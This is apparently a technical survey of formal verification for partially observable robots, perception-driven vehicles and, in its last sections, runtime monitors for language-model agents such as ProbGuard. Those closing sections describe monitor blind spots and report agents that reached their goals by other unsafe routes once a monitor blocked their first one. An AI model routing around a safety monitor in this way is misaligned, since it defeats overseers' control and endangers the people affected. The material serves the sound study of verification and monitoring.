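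After each round, the program can explore further, add beliefs to the grid, or recalculate the weights of old transitions using the new grid. It concentrates on beliefs that a nearly optimal policy reaches and whose upper bound is well above a lower bound from some simple policy. By default the grid starts with steps of 1/3, and the program doubles the resolution for observations whose beliefs lie far from their grid neighbors. The engineer can stop the program at any time and still have a valid upper bound.

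The following table combines results from the 2020 and 2022 papers. In *Refuel*, a vehicle with limited energy must reach a target without seeing its exact position. In *Drone*, an obstacle moves at random and is visible only when it is nearby.

| Benchmark | Hidden states | Value if the state were visible | Upper bound, steps of 1/4 | Best upper bound | Best lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
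| Refuel 06 | 208 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Refuel 08 | 470 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Drone 4-1 | 1,226 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Crypt 6 | about 70,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For *Refuel 06*, the coarse grid took less than a second, and refinement found the exact value within a minute. *Refuel 08* has only about twice as many states, but a grid with steps of 1/12 exceeded the 32 GB of memory.

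*Crypt 6* has finitely many reachable beliefs, about 20,000. Storm explored all of them in 8.5 seconds and obtained the exact value, 0.20. A grid with steps of 1/12 took 155 seconds and gave only an upper bound, 0.84. Checking whether the number of reachable beliefs is finite is therefore worthwhile before introducing a grid. Bork and colleagues note that the number of hidden states is a poor guide to how hard a POMDP is to verify.

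### Bounds from below

Any actual policy gives a lower bound, because the best policy must do at least as well. For example, always guessing 0 succeeds with probability 0.7 at belief 0.3, so the best policy's success probability there is at least 0.7. Reversing the grid construction doesn't give a lower bound, because a convex function lies below the straight line between two of its points.

The 2022 method uses this when it stops exploring. Bork and colleagues calculate the success probability of a fixed policy from each hidden state and average these values using the belief. They can also remove some of the probability from a belief so that the rest, rescaled, matches a simpler one. If $\Delta$ is the probability removed and $\tilde b$ the simpler belief, then for reachability

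$$V(b) \ge (1-\Delta)\,V(\tilde b),$$

since the worst that can happen in the removed cases is failure. For the hidden bit, removing the 0.3 probability of a 1 leaves "certainly 0" and gives the bound $0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$. So the same belief that contributed to the overestimate of 1.0 gives an exact lower bound here.

In the experiments, the fixed-policy method alone usually did well. On a network benchmark with about 200,000 hidden states, it showed in 290 seconds that the best expected reward is at least 769, and a grid gave an upper bound of 819. Adding the second technique raised the time to 6,640 seconds without improving the bound. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) uses another approximation from below, the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the belief.

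A lower bound can also be valid but useless. In experiments from 2026, *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* placed a robot in small grids with randomly chosen holes that it had to avoid forever. On grids of 25 cells, Storm explored about 18 million beliefs in nearly four minutes but returned a lower bound of 0, because it had no safe policy to use where exploration stopped. PAYNT, a program that searches directly for small controllers, took less than 0.01 seconds to find memoryless policies that stayed safe with probability above 0.5.

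Limiting the controller's memory makes the search for a policy decidable, though still NP-complete for deterministic controllers, according to *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025). Checking a given controller takes polynomial time. The search becomes difficult when the controller needs a lot of memory. In one 2026 benchmark, a robot has to move right 50 times and then down. PAYNT found no suitable controller within 600 seconds, while a new method that learns a controller from a sampling-based planner's choices found one with 53 memory states in 139 seconds. *Search and Explore* (2023) combines controller search with belief exploration, which improved the value of the resulting controllers by up to 40%.

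More computation doesn't always bring the upper and lower bounds together. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* cites a proof that no algorithm can approximate the best reachability probability of every POMDP, even to within one third. The paper gives an algorithm whose bounds meet if the current state, action and observation always determine the next state. This condition holds for a robot that can see everything about its state except which of several maps is correct, but not for the robot in the flat, which may not be able to tell whether its wheels slipped.

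### What an upper or a lower bound can prove

Bounds on the best achievable probability have different uses depending on whether the target is a failure or the goal.

| Result | Target is a failure | Target is the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound of 0.1 | No policy fails with probability above 0.1 | No policy succeeds with probability above 0.1 |
| Lower bound of 0.9 | Some policy fails with probability at least 0.9 | Some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.9 |

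A belief grid can therefore prove that failure is rare, even if an attacker chooses the actions, or that a requirement is impossible to meet. For *Refuel 08*, the upper bound of 0.51 rules out a success probability of 0.6, which the coarser bound of 0.76 did not. But no upper bound can show that success is likely. The first grid for the hidden bit gave 1.0, although no policy is right more than 70% of the time.

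An engineer also cannot subtract the failure bound from 1 to get a lower bound on success. Even if every policy crashes with probability at most 0.1, the robot may never arrive, because it could stand still. Counting a timeout as a failure doesn't help, because the bound covers every policy, and a policy that never moves always times out. The subtraction is valid for a single fixed policy whose runs all end in either success or failure. Neary and colleagues' lower bound also applies to one particular system.

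The direction of the error also changes when the agent tries to minimize failure. The extra information from the grid helps the agent avoid danger, so the finite model underestimates the lowest achievable failure probability. An engineer who used this figure as a safety guarantee would overestimate the system's safety.

Discounting has a similar effect. Giving less weight to late successes is cautious, but discounting also gives less weight to late failures. Bork and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid discounting in some safety analyses.

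### Grouping hidden states and splitting the groups

Zhang, Wu and Lin (2017), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for POMDPs*, also bound failure from above, but they simplify the hidden states instead of the beliefs. They first include the observation in each state, then group states that have the same observation and the same labels, such as "failed". For groups $C$ and $C'$, the transition weight is

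$$\hat T(C,a,C') = \max_{s \in C} \sum_{s' \in C'} T(s,a,s').$$

The maximum may come from a different state for each destination, so the weights leaving a group can sum to more than 1.

A relation called safe simulation connects the two models. Suppose hidden state $s$ corresponds to group $C$. For every action, it must be possible to distribute the next-state probabilities from $s$ among corresponding groups without exceeding the weights leaving $C$. States may correspond only to groups with the same observation and labels. Applying this step by step shows that any set of paths in the POMDP has a corresponding set in the grouped model with at least as much total weight. This is the reverse of the inequality for composed subsystems, where the environment's paths have at least the model's probability. (One formula in the paper prints the simulation relation the wrong way round, but the theorem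 uses the correct direction.)

The theorem covers requirements such as "the probability of failing within $k$ steps is at most $p$". If the grouped model satisfies one, so does the POMDP. The fixed number of steps keeps the problem decidable and ensures that a finite set of paths can demonstrate any violation. It also limits how far the excess weight can grow. If a group has weight 1 for staying and 0.25 for failing, its total failure weight reaches 1 after four steps, and the bound then rules out no failure probability.

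If the grouped model violates the requirement, the program collects failing paths until their total exceeds $p$, then calculates the probability of the corresponding paths in the POMDP. If this also exceeds $p$, the violation is real. Otherwise the program splits a group to reduce the excess weight and checks again. The loop must end because the POMDP is finite, but in the worst case it ends with the original model.

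In the paper's example, the probability of failing within 20 steps must stay below 0.45. The POMDP has 23 hidden states, and the first grouped model has four. From the start, the system fails immediately with probability 0.25 and moves to a state with the observation "odd" with probability 0.475. That state fails at the next step with probability 0.25, but the model uses 0.5, the probability for another state in the same group. The two paths therefore have a total weight of $0.25 + 0.475 \times 0.5 = 0.4875$ in the model, while their real probability is $0.25 + 0.475 \times 0.25 \approx 0.369$.

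The program separates the more dangerous state and gets a second false alarm, this time because a harmless state shares a group with riskier ones. After another split, the model has six states and four failing paths with a total weight of about 0.485. The total probability of these paths in the POMDP is also high enough to violate the requirement.

The grouped model is smaller but still partially observable, so checking it still means searching over policies that depend on the observation history. Zhang and colleagues suggest a sampling-based planner for this, but a limited run could miss the worst policy, and the program might then accept an unsafe system. The paper tests the method only on this example and leaves a complete implementation to future work.

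### What the methods need and how far they scale

All of these calculations need a known, finite POMDP with a probability for every transition and observation. The flat could meet this requirement if an engineer measured how often the wheels slip. Nobody had an accurate model of how the Warthog turns on gravel, and a belief calculated from the wrong model would have the same error.

For a robot with continuous positions, these programs also need a finite model to start from, which introduces another abstraction error. *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems* (Meng and Liu, 2023) proves that, for a class of fully observed systems, a sound finite model exists with as little excess behavior as desired, though it may be too large to use.

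The network benchmark with about 200,000 hidden states is the largest in the 2020 and 2022 experiments. The main comparison in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) uses POMDPs with at most 356 hidden states, but even these can produce very large belief models. For a *Refuel* benchmark with 270 hidden states, Storm explored about 26 million beliefs in 289 seconds and found a policy that succeeds with probability 0.72.

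## Markov chains counted from data: a taxiing aircraft and language-model agents

Belief models need a probability for every observation in every hidden state, which nobody can write down when the observations are camera images. But an engineer can collect images labeled with their true state, count how often the perception network misclassifies each state, and use the frequencies as transition probabilities in a Markov chain.

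*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From a single camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. A controller uses these estimates to steer left, steer right or go straight on.

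### Replacing the camera with a table of errors

The model has five ranges for the position and three for the heading, which makes 15 states. It also has error states for an aircraft that is more than 8 metres off the centre line or more than 35 degrees off course. A confusion matrix records how the network classified the images from each true state. This is the matrix for heading, from 11,108 images:

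| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities. For example, the network classifies a straight heading as left with probability $2{,}139/7{,}035 \approx 0.304$. A second matrix covers the position. At each step, the Markov chain draws one estimate of the position and one of the heading, the controller responds to them, and a simple rule determines the aircraft's next state. The chain's size doesn't depend on the size of the network, and a model checker can analyse 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds.

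Errors accumulate from step to step. Multiplying out the published probabilities gives an aircraft that starts on the centre line with a straight heading a 0.08 probability of leaving the taxiway within ten steps and a 0.10 probability of turning too far.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also add a check that rejects an image if the network's internal activity resembles its activity during earlier misreadings. About 82% of images pass. After a rejection the system takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row it stops. Over three steps, the check lowers the probability of leaving the taxiway from 0.009 to 0.004 and the probability of turning too far from 0.017 to 0.008.

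The probabilities calculated from the counts are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals for the results. This is much slower, and their program could not get beyond three steps within two hours. To get that far, they left out every misreading that never occurred in the data, such as a left heading read as right. But this error could still have a probability of up to 0.0014, at 95% confidence, after 2,101 images without it.

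### Errors that come in runs

The chain draws new perception errors at every step, whatever happened at the step before. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that their test images are independent samples from a fixed distribution. This justifies the probabilities in the table, but it doesn't make successive images on a real taxiway independent, since they share conditions such as a low sun.

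Suppose perception fails 10% of the time and three failures in a row cause an accident. If failures are independent, three given consecutive steps all fail with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$. But if perception works perfectly on nine days out of ten and fails throughout the tenth, it still fails 10% of the time, and three given consecutive steps on the same day all fail with probability 0.1, which is a hundred times higher. Counting failures over more images would confirm the 10% rate but would not reveal this dependence.

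The independent model can also overestimate the risk. If a single failure were enough to cause an accident, the model would give a probability of $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$ for an accident within three steps, while the true probability would still be 0.1. A chain of this kind therefore gives neither a sound upper bound nor a sound lower bound.

This is the same problem as merging the two doorway cells of the flat. The light is part of the environment's state, but the model merges the bright and dark versions of each position. A misreading is evidence that the taxiway is dark, so it makes another misreading more likely, but the merged state cannot represent this. The check on images has the same weakness. An image fails it with probability 0.179, so ten failures in a row would have a probability of about 0.00000003 if they were independent. If fog made every image fail on one day in a thousand, the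 aircraft would stop far more often than this figure implies.

### Ranges for the detection probability

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace the counted probabilities with ranges. Their example is a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, where perception either detects the obstacle or misses it. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and build an interval model in three steps:

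1. Count how often the network detects the obstacle in each bin.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin's detection probability, with the allowed error probability $\alpha$ divided equally among the bins.
3. Widen each interval in both directions by an estimate of how much the detection probability varies within the bin. The estimate comes from a smooth curve (a logistic regression) fitted to all the data.

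The third step is necessary because the confidence interval covers only the average over a bin, and the car may spend more time at the worse end. Narrow bins need less widening but contain fewer images, which makes their confidence intervals wider.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the true probability of stopping in time lies between the lowest and highest values the interval model allows. The proof assumes that the widening in each bin is at least as large as the real variation, but the fitted curve does not guarantee this. It also needs a cautious model of the car's movement and braking, which standard methods provide.

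They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11. The perception data came from 181,000 images taken during 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of 500 separate braking tests, which started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The method's range contained the measured result at every bin width they tried. Without the widening, the range contained it only for narrow bins, and the model built from plain frequencies never did.

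The proof still assumes that the detection probability at each step depends only on the current state. The confidence intervals also assume that the images are independent, although each approach produces about 360 in quick succession. A bin 5 metres wide holds roughly nine images from each approach. If the detector always gave the same output for all nine, the bin would contain 500 independent observations instead of more than 4,000, and its confidence interval would be about three times too narrow. The good results in CARLA suggest that the widening was large enough to compensate for such errors there, but the theorem does not cover them.

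### Separate models for bright and dark taxiways

If the engineer knows what causes runs of errors, the model can include that cause. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divide the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network classifies the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. Watson and colleagues build one Markov chain for each kind of light and treat 20 steps in constant light as a scenario.

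They summarise each scenario by a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$. The entry $A(s,s')$ is the probability that an aircraft starting in $s$ is in $s'$ after 20 steps without an error, and $b(s)$ is the probability that an error occurs before then. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

$$(A_1 A_2,\; b_1 + A_1 b_2),$$

because an aircraft fails either in the first scenario or, having survived it, in the second. Suppose a scenario has two states and leads from the first to an error with probability 0.2, back to the first with probability 0.6 and to the second with probability 0.2. From the second state, an error has probability 0.1. Running the scenario twice from the first state then fails with probability $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.34$.

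The method loses no precision at the switch, because $A_1$ supplies the exact entry distribution of the second scenario, whereas the framework of Neary and colleagues requires the engineer to assume the worst entry state. The method's precision depends on knowing the order of the scenarios and on switching after exactly 20 steps, wherever the aircraft is. Watson and colleagues also apply the method to a simulated racing car, whose track segments take varying amounts of time. They give each segment 30 steps. A car that finishes early waits for the next segment, and a car that doesn't finish in time counts as a failure.

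For TaxiNet, they calculate the highest error probability over all starting distributions in which the aircraft is on the centre line with a straight heading at least 90% of the time:

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Highest error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Light redrawn at every step | Light redrawn at every step | 0.307 |

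The last row shows the older method, which puts all images in one confusion matrix. Its prediction is ten times too high for bright conditions and far too low for dark ones, but it is reasonable as an average over many days. The accuracies imply that about 43% of the images are bright. If 43% of trips were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the average of the separate figures would be about 0.33. Correlated errors therefore distort the average much less here than in the example with three failures in a row, but an airport deciding whether to allow the system after sunset needs the separate figures.

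Treating the position and heading errors as independent within a single step may matter too. The 2023 chain draws them separately, while Watson and colleagues count them together. Running the 2023 chain for 40 steps gives an error probability of about 0.59, nearly twice the 0.307 in the last row. The two models may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the separate draws.

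If the order of bright and dark periods is unknown, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the distribution of states that ensures the next scenario fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, whatever the light, and that the distribution of surviving aircraft meets the condition again. The probability of an error within $k$ scenarios is then at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$. This is less demanding than requiring the bound to hold from every entry state, since a few aircraft may start in bad states if most start in good ones.

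For TaxiNet they find such a condition with $\epsilon = 0.306$, which gives a bound of 0.52 for two scenarios and 0.77 for four. Two dark scenarios can fail with probability 0.551 in the table, which exceeds the bound, because some starting distributions there don't meet the condition. Watson and colleagues advise against taking the exact numbers too seriously because their models simplify the real systems.

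Within each scenario, the errors are still modeled as independent from step to step, but a wet taxiway or a dirty lens can cause a run of errors in bright light too. The engineer has to anticipate each such cause and give it its own scenario and images.

### Testing whether the model fits a new environment

An airport may also have conditions that the original images don't include. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, build an interval model from data in one environment and then use data from another to test whether the model still applies. The result has three parts:

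- With confidence $1-\alpha$, the interval model contains the true behaviour in the original environment.
- Any system that the interval model contains succeeds with probability at least $1-\beta$.
- Given the new data, the interval model contains the behaviour in the new environment with probability $1-\gamma$.

For the third part, Peper and colleagues begin with a uniform distribution over the possible error frequencies in each state and update it with the new data. From the updated distribution, they compute the probability that the true frequencies lie within the model's ranges. This gives one confidence value per state, and they use the median as the confidence for the whole model.

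In their first experiment, a simulated agent moves towards a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. The median confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four tests in an unchanged environment, and 0 in ten tests with a constant error added to the estimates. But these errors were large enough to reduce the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50% or less, so counting failures would also have revealed them. Peper and colleagues left out smaller errors because they could not tell whether the model should still apply.

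The median is useful as a warning, but it does not provide the third part of the guarantee, which requires the frequencies in every state to lie within their ranges. The calculation treats the states separately, so the probability that all of them meet this requirement is the product of the individual values. For 50 states with a confidence of 0.78 each, the product is about 0.000004, and the model would fail the test in the environment it came from. Even the lowest single value, which Peper and colleagues call conservative, is only an upper limit on this probability.

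The second experiment uses images of a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. The verified success probability is 0.9991, but only when the car starts close to the goal at nearly full speed. Both experiments also draw new noise at each step. A test that compares frequencies state by state could not distinguish an airport where one image in ten is dark at random from one where one day in ten is dark.

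### Bounds that hold for a whole trip

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) treats each trip, rather than each image, as one data point, so its guarantee holds however strongly the errors within a trip depend on one another. Suppose an engineer records 99 trips, notes the largest position error on each and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the next trip comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its largest error is at most the 90th value with probability at least 90%.

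Geng and colleagues refine this by allowing different error bounds in different regions of the state space, since a camera, for example, may be less accurate at high speed. They calculate every position the vehicle could reach if its errors stay within these bounds. If none of these positions is unsafe, the whole trip is safe with at least the chosen probability. They tested the method on the hill-climbing car and on a small racing car with a laser scanner.

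The drawback is that 99 trips count as only 99 observations, even if they contain 100,000 images. If one day in ten is dark, a 90% bound may also exclude every dark day. To include them, the engineer must choose a higher probability, which requires a larger error bound and makes it harder to show that the vehicle avoids every unsafe position.

### A Markov chain for a language-model agent

Agents built on large language models raise the same questions. The language model reads an instruction and the results of earlier actions, then chooses the next action, such as using a software tool or moving a robot. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to predict unsafe behaviour before it happens.

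An expert first chooses predicates, statements about the situation that are either true or false. For a household robot that must not leave a hot stove unattended for too long, they are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for more than the permitted time". Each combination of answers is one state of a Markov chain. The program runs the agent many times, counts the transitions $n_{ss'}$ from state $s$ to state $s'$ and estimates

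$$\hat P(s' \mid s) = \frac{n_{ss'} + 1}{n_s + k_s}.$$

Here $n_s$ is the total number of transitions from $s$, and $k_s$ is the number of next states that the expert considers possible. The added 1 prevents the program from treating a transition as impossible just because it never occurred. If a state has five possible next states, one of them unsafe, and the agent left it 30 times without entering the unsafe one, the estimated probability of entering the unsafe state is $1/35 \approx 0.03$.

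While the agent runs, a model checker calculates the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If the probability falls below a threshold $\theta$, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

### What the statistical bound covers

Wang and colleagues give a condition on the number of recorded runs. If it holds, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the recorded data,

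$$\big|\mathbb{P}_{\hat M}(\text{safe}) - \mathbb{P}_{M}(\text{safe})\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat M$ is the learned chain and $M$ the true one. The bound covers sampling error only. It assumes that a true chain over the chosen predicates exists, or in other words that the grouped process is Markov. Wang and colleagues call this assumption a primary threat to their results and state that the bound does not cover a poor choice of predicates.

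The household tasks need between 530 and 100,000 runs for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. The same method would need impractically many runs for driving scenarios, because the vehicle stays in one abstract state for thousands of steps at a time and tiny errors in the rare transitions have large effects. For these scenarios, Wang and colleagues switch to a weaker guarantee that covers only the safety property being checked and needs between 185 and 1,016 runs.

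The inequality for simple success rates also gives 185 runs for an error of 0.1. An engineer with 185 complete runs could therefore estimate how often the agent stays safe from the start of a task by counting the safe runs, without building or assuming a Markov chain. The chain is useful mainly because it also gives predictions in the middle of a task.

Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task or scenario. By the same inequality, 30 runs determine a simple success rate only to within 0.25.

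### Early warnings and false alarms

The driving tests use Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. Many traffic laws have deadlines, such as stopping within 10 seconds of a yellow light. Wang and colleagues add a countdown to the state, so the chain has a state for a missed deadline. This is the same remedy as adding the remaining time to a policy's input.

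The monitor warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. With $\theta = 0.3$, the warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, and no safe drive set off an alarm. Raising $\theta$ to 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor then raised an alarm on every safe drive too. Earlier warnings alone don't show that a monitor is better, because one that always sounds an alarm at the start would warn even earlier.

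In the household tests, the agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old language model:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent, $\theta = 0.3$ | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stops the agent, $\theta = 0.5$ | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent, $\theta = 0.7$ | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent, $\theta = 0.9$ | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Adds a warning, $\theta = 0.9$ | 14.1% | 47.7% |

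The warning looks like the best compromise. It reduces unsafe runs by about two thirds and keeps about four fifths of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent at $\theta = 0.5$ leads to more unsafe runs and fewer completed tasks than the warning does. These are measured results, so they do not depend on whether the chain's probabilities are right. They show that the monitor helps with these tasks and this agent, but a threshold of 0.9 does not mean that the agent stays safe in 90% of runs.

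One reason is that the chain describes the agent without a monitor. A warning in the prompt changes the agent's behavior, so the recorded transitions no longer predict what it will do. The probability is therefore relevant to deciding whether to intervene, but not to what happens afterwards.

### What the predicates leave out

A language model's next action can depend on anything in its conversation, but the predicates reduce the conversation to a few true-or-false values. Suppose the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on. It leaves the stove unattended for too long with probability 0.6 if the user has also asked it to fetch a package from the porch, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. If 20% of the recorded runs include the package request, the chain's estimated risk is $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.16$.

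The monitor then predicts that the robot will stay safe with probability 0.84 in both situations, although the true values are 0.40 and 0.95. No threshold can separate the two situations, so the monitor intervenes in neither with $\theta = 0.7$ and in both with $\theta = 0.9$. A predicate for "another request is waiting" would solve this problem, just as memory of earlier states does in other finite models, but the expert has to know which part of the conversation matters.

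The states in the kitchen example also leave out elapsed time. The third predicate changes only when the permitted time runs out, so if the limit is ten minutes, a robot that left the stove nine minutes ago is in the same state as one that has just left, even though their risks are very different. A countdown like the one for traffic laws would distinguish them, but it would add many more states.

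The agent can also change. A new version of the language model, a reworded system prompt or an additional tool may alter every transition probability, while the monitor continues to use the old counts. An inaccurate simulator causes a similar problem, but here a software update can cause it overnight. Wang and colleagues record all runs before deployment and do not update the chain during monitoring. An engineer could compare new runs with the old frequencies, as Peper and colleagues do, but this would again miss changes that affect only the order of events within the abstract states.

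### Blocking actions and completing tasks safely

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (August 2026), Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues review 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. They find no system that gives a formal safety guarantee for a complete task. Monitoring during operation is the most mature approach, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

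Errors can also enter when the requirement is written in formal terms. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary descriptions of tasks into a formal planning language with the correct meaning in only 25% to 34% of cases. If a safety rule were mistranslated in this way, even a perfect verifier would check the wrong property.

The survey also describes a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes to their goal. A chain counted from unmonitored runs would not have predicted these routes if the agents took them only after the monitor had blocked their first route. The result about blocked actions comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of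 the field's nine main claims as very uncertain because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains.
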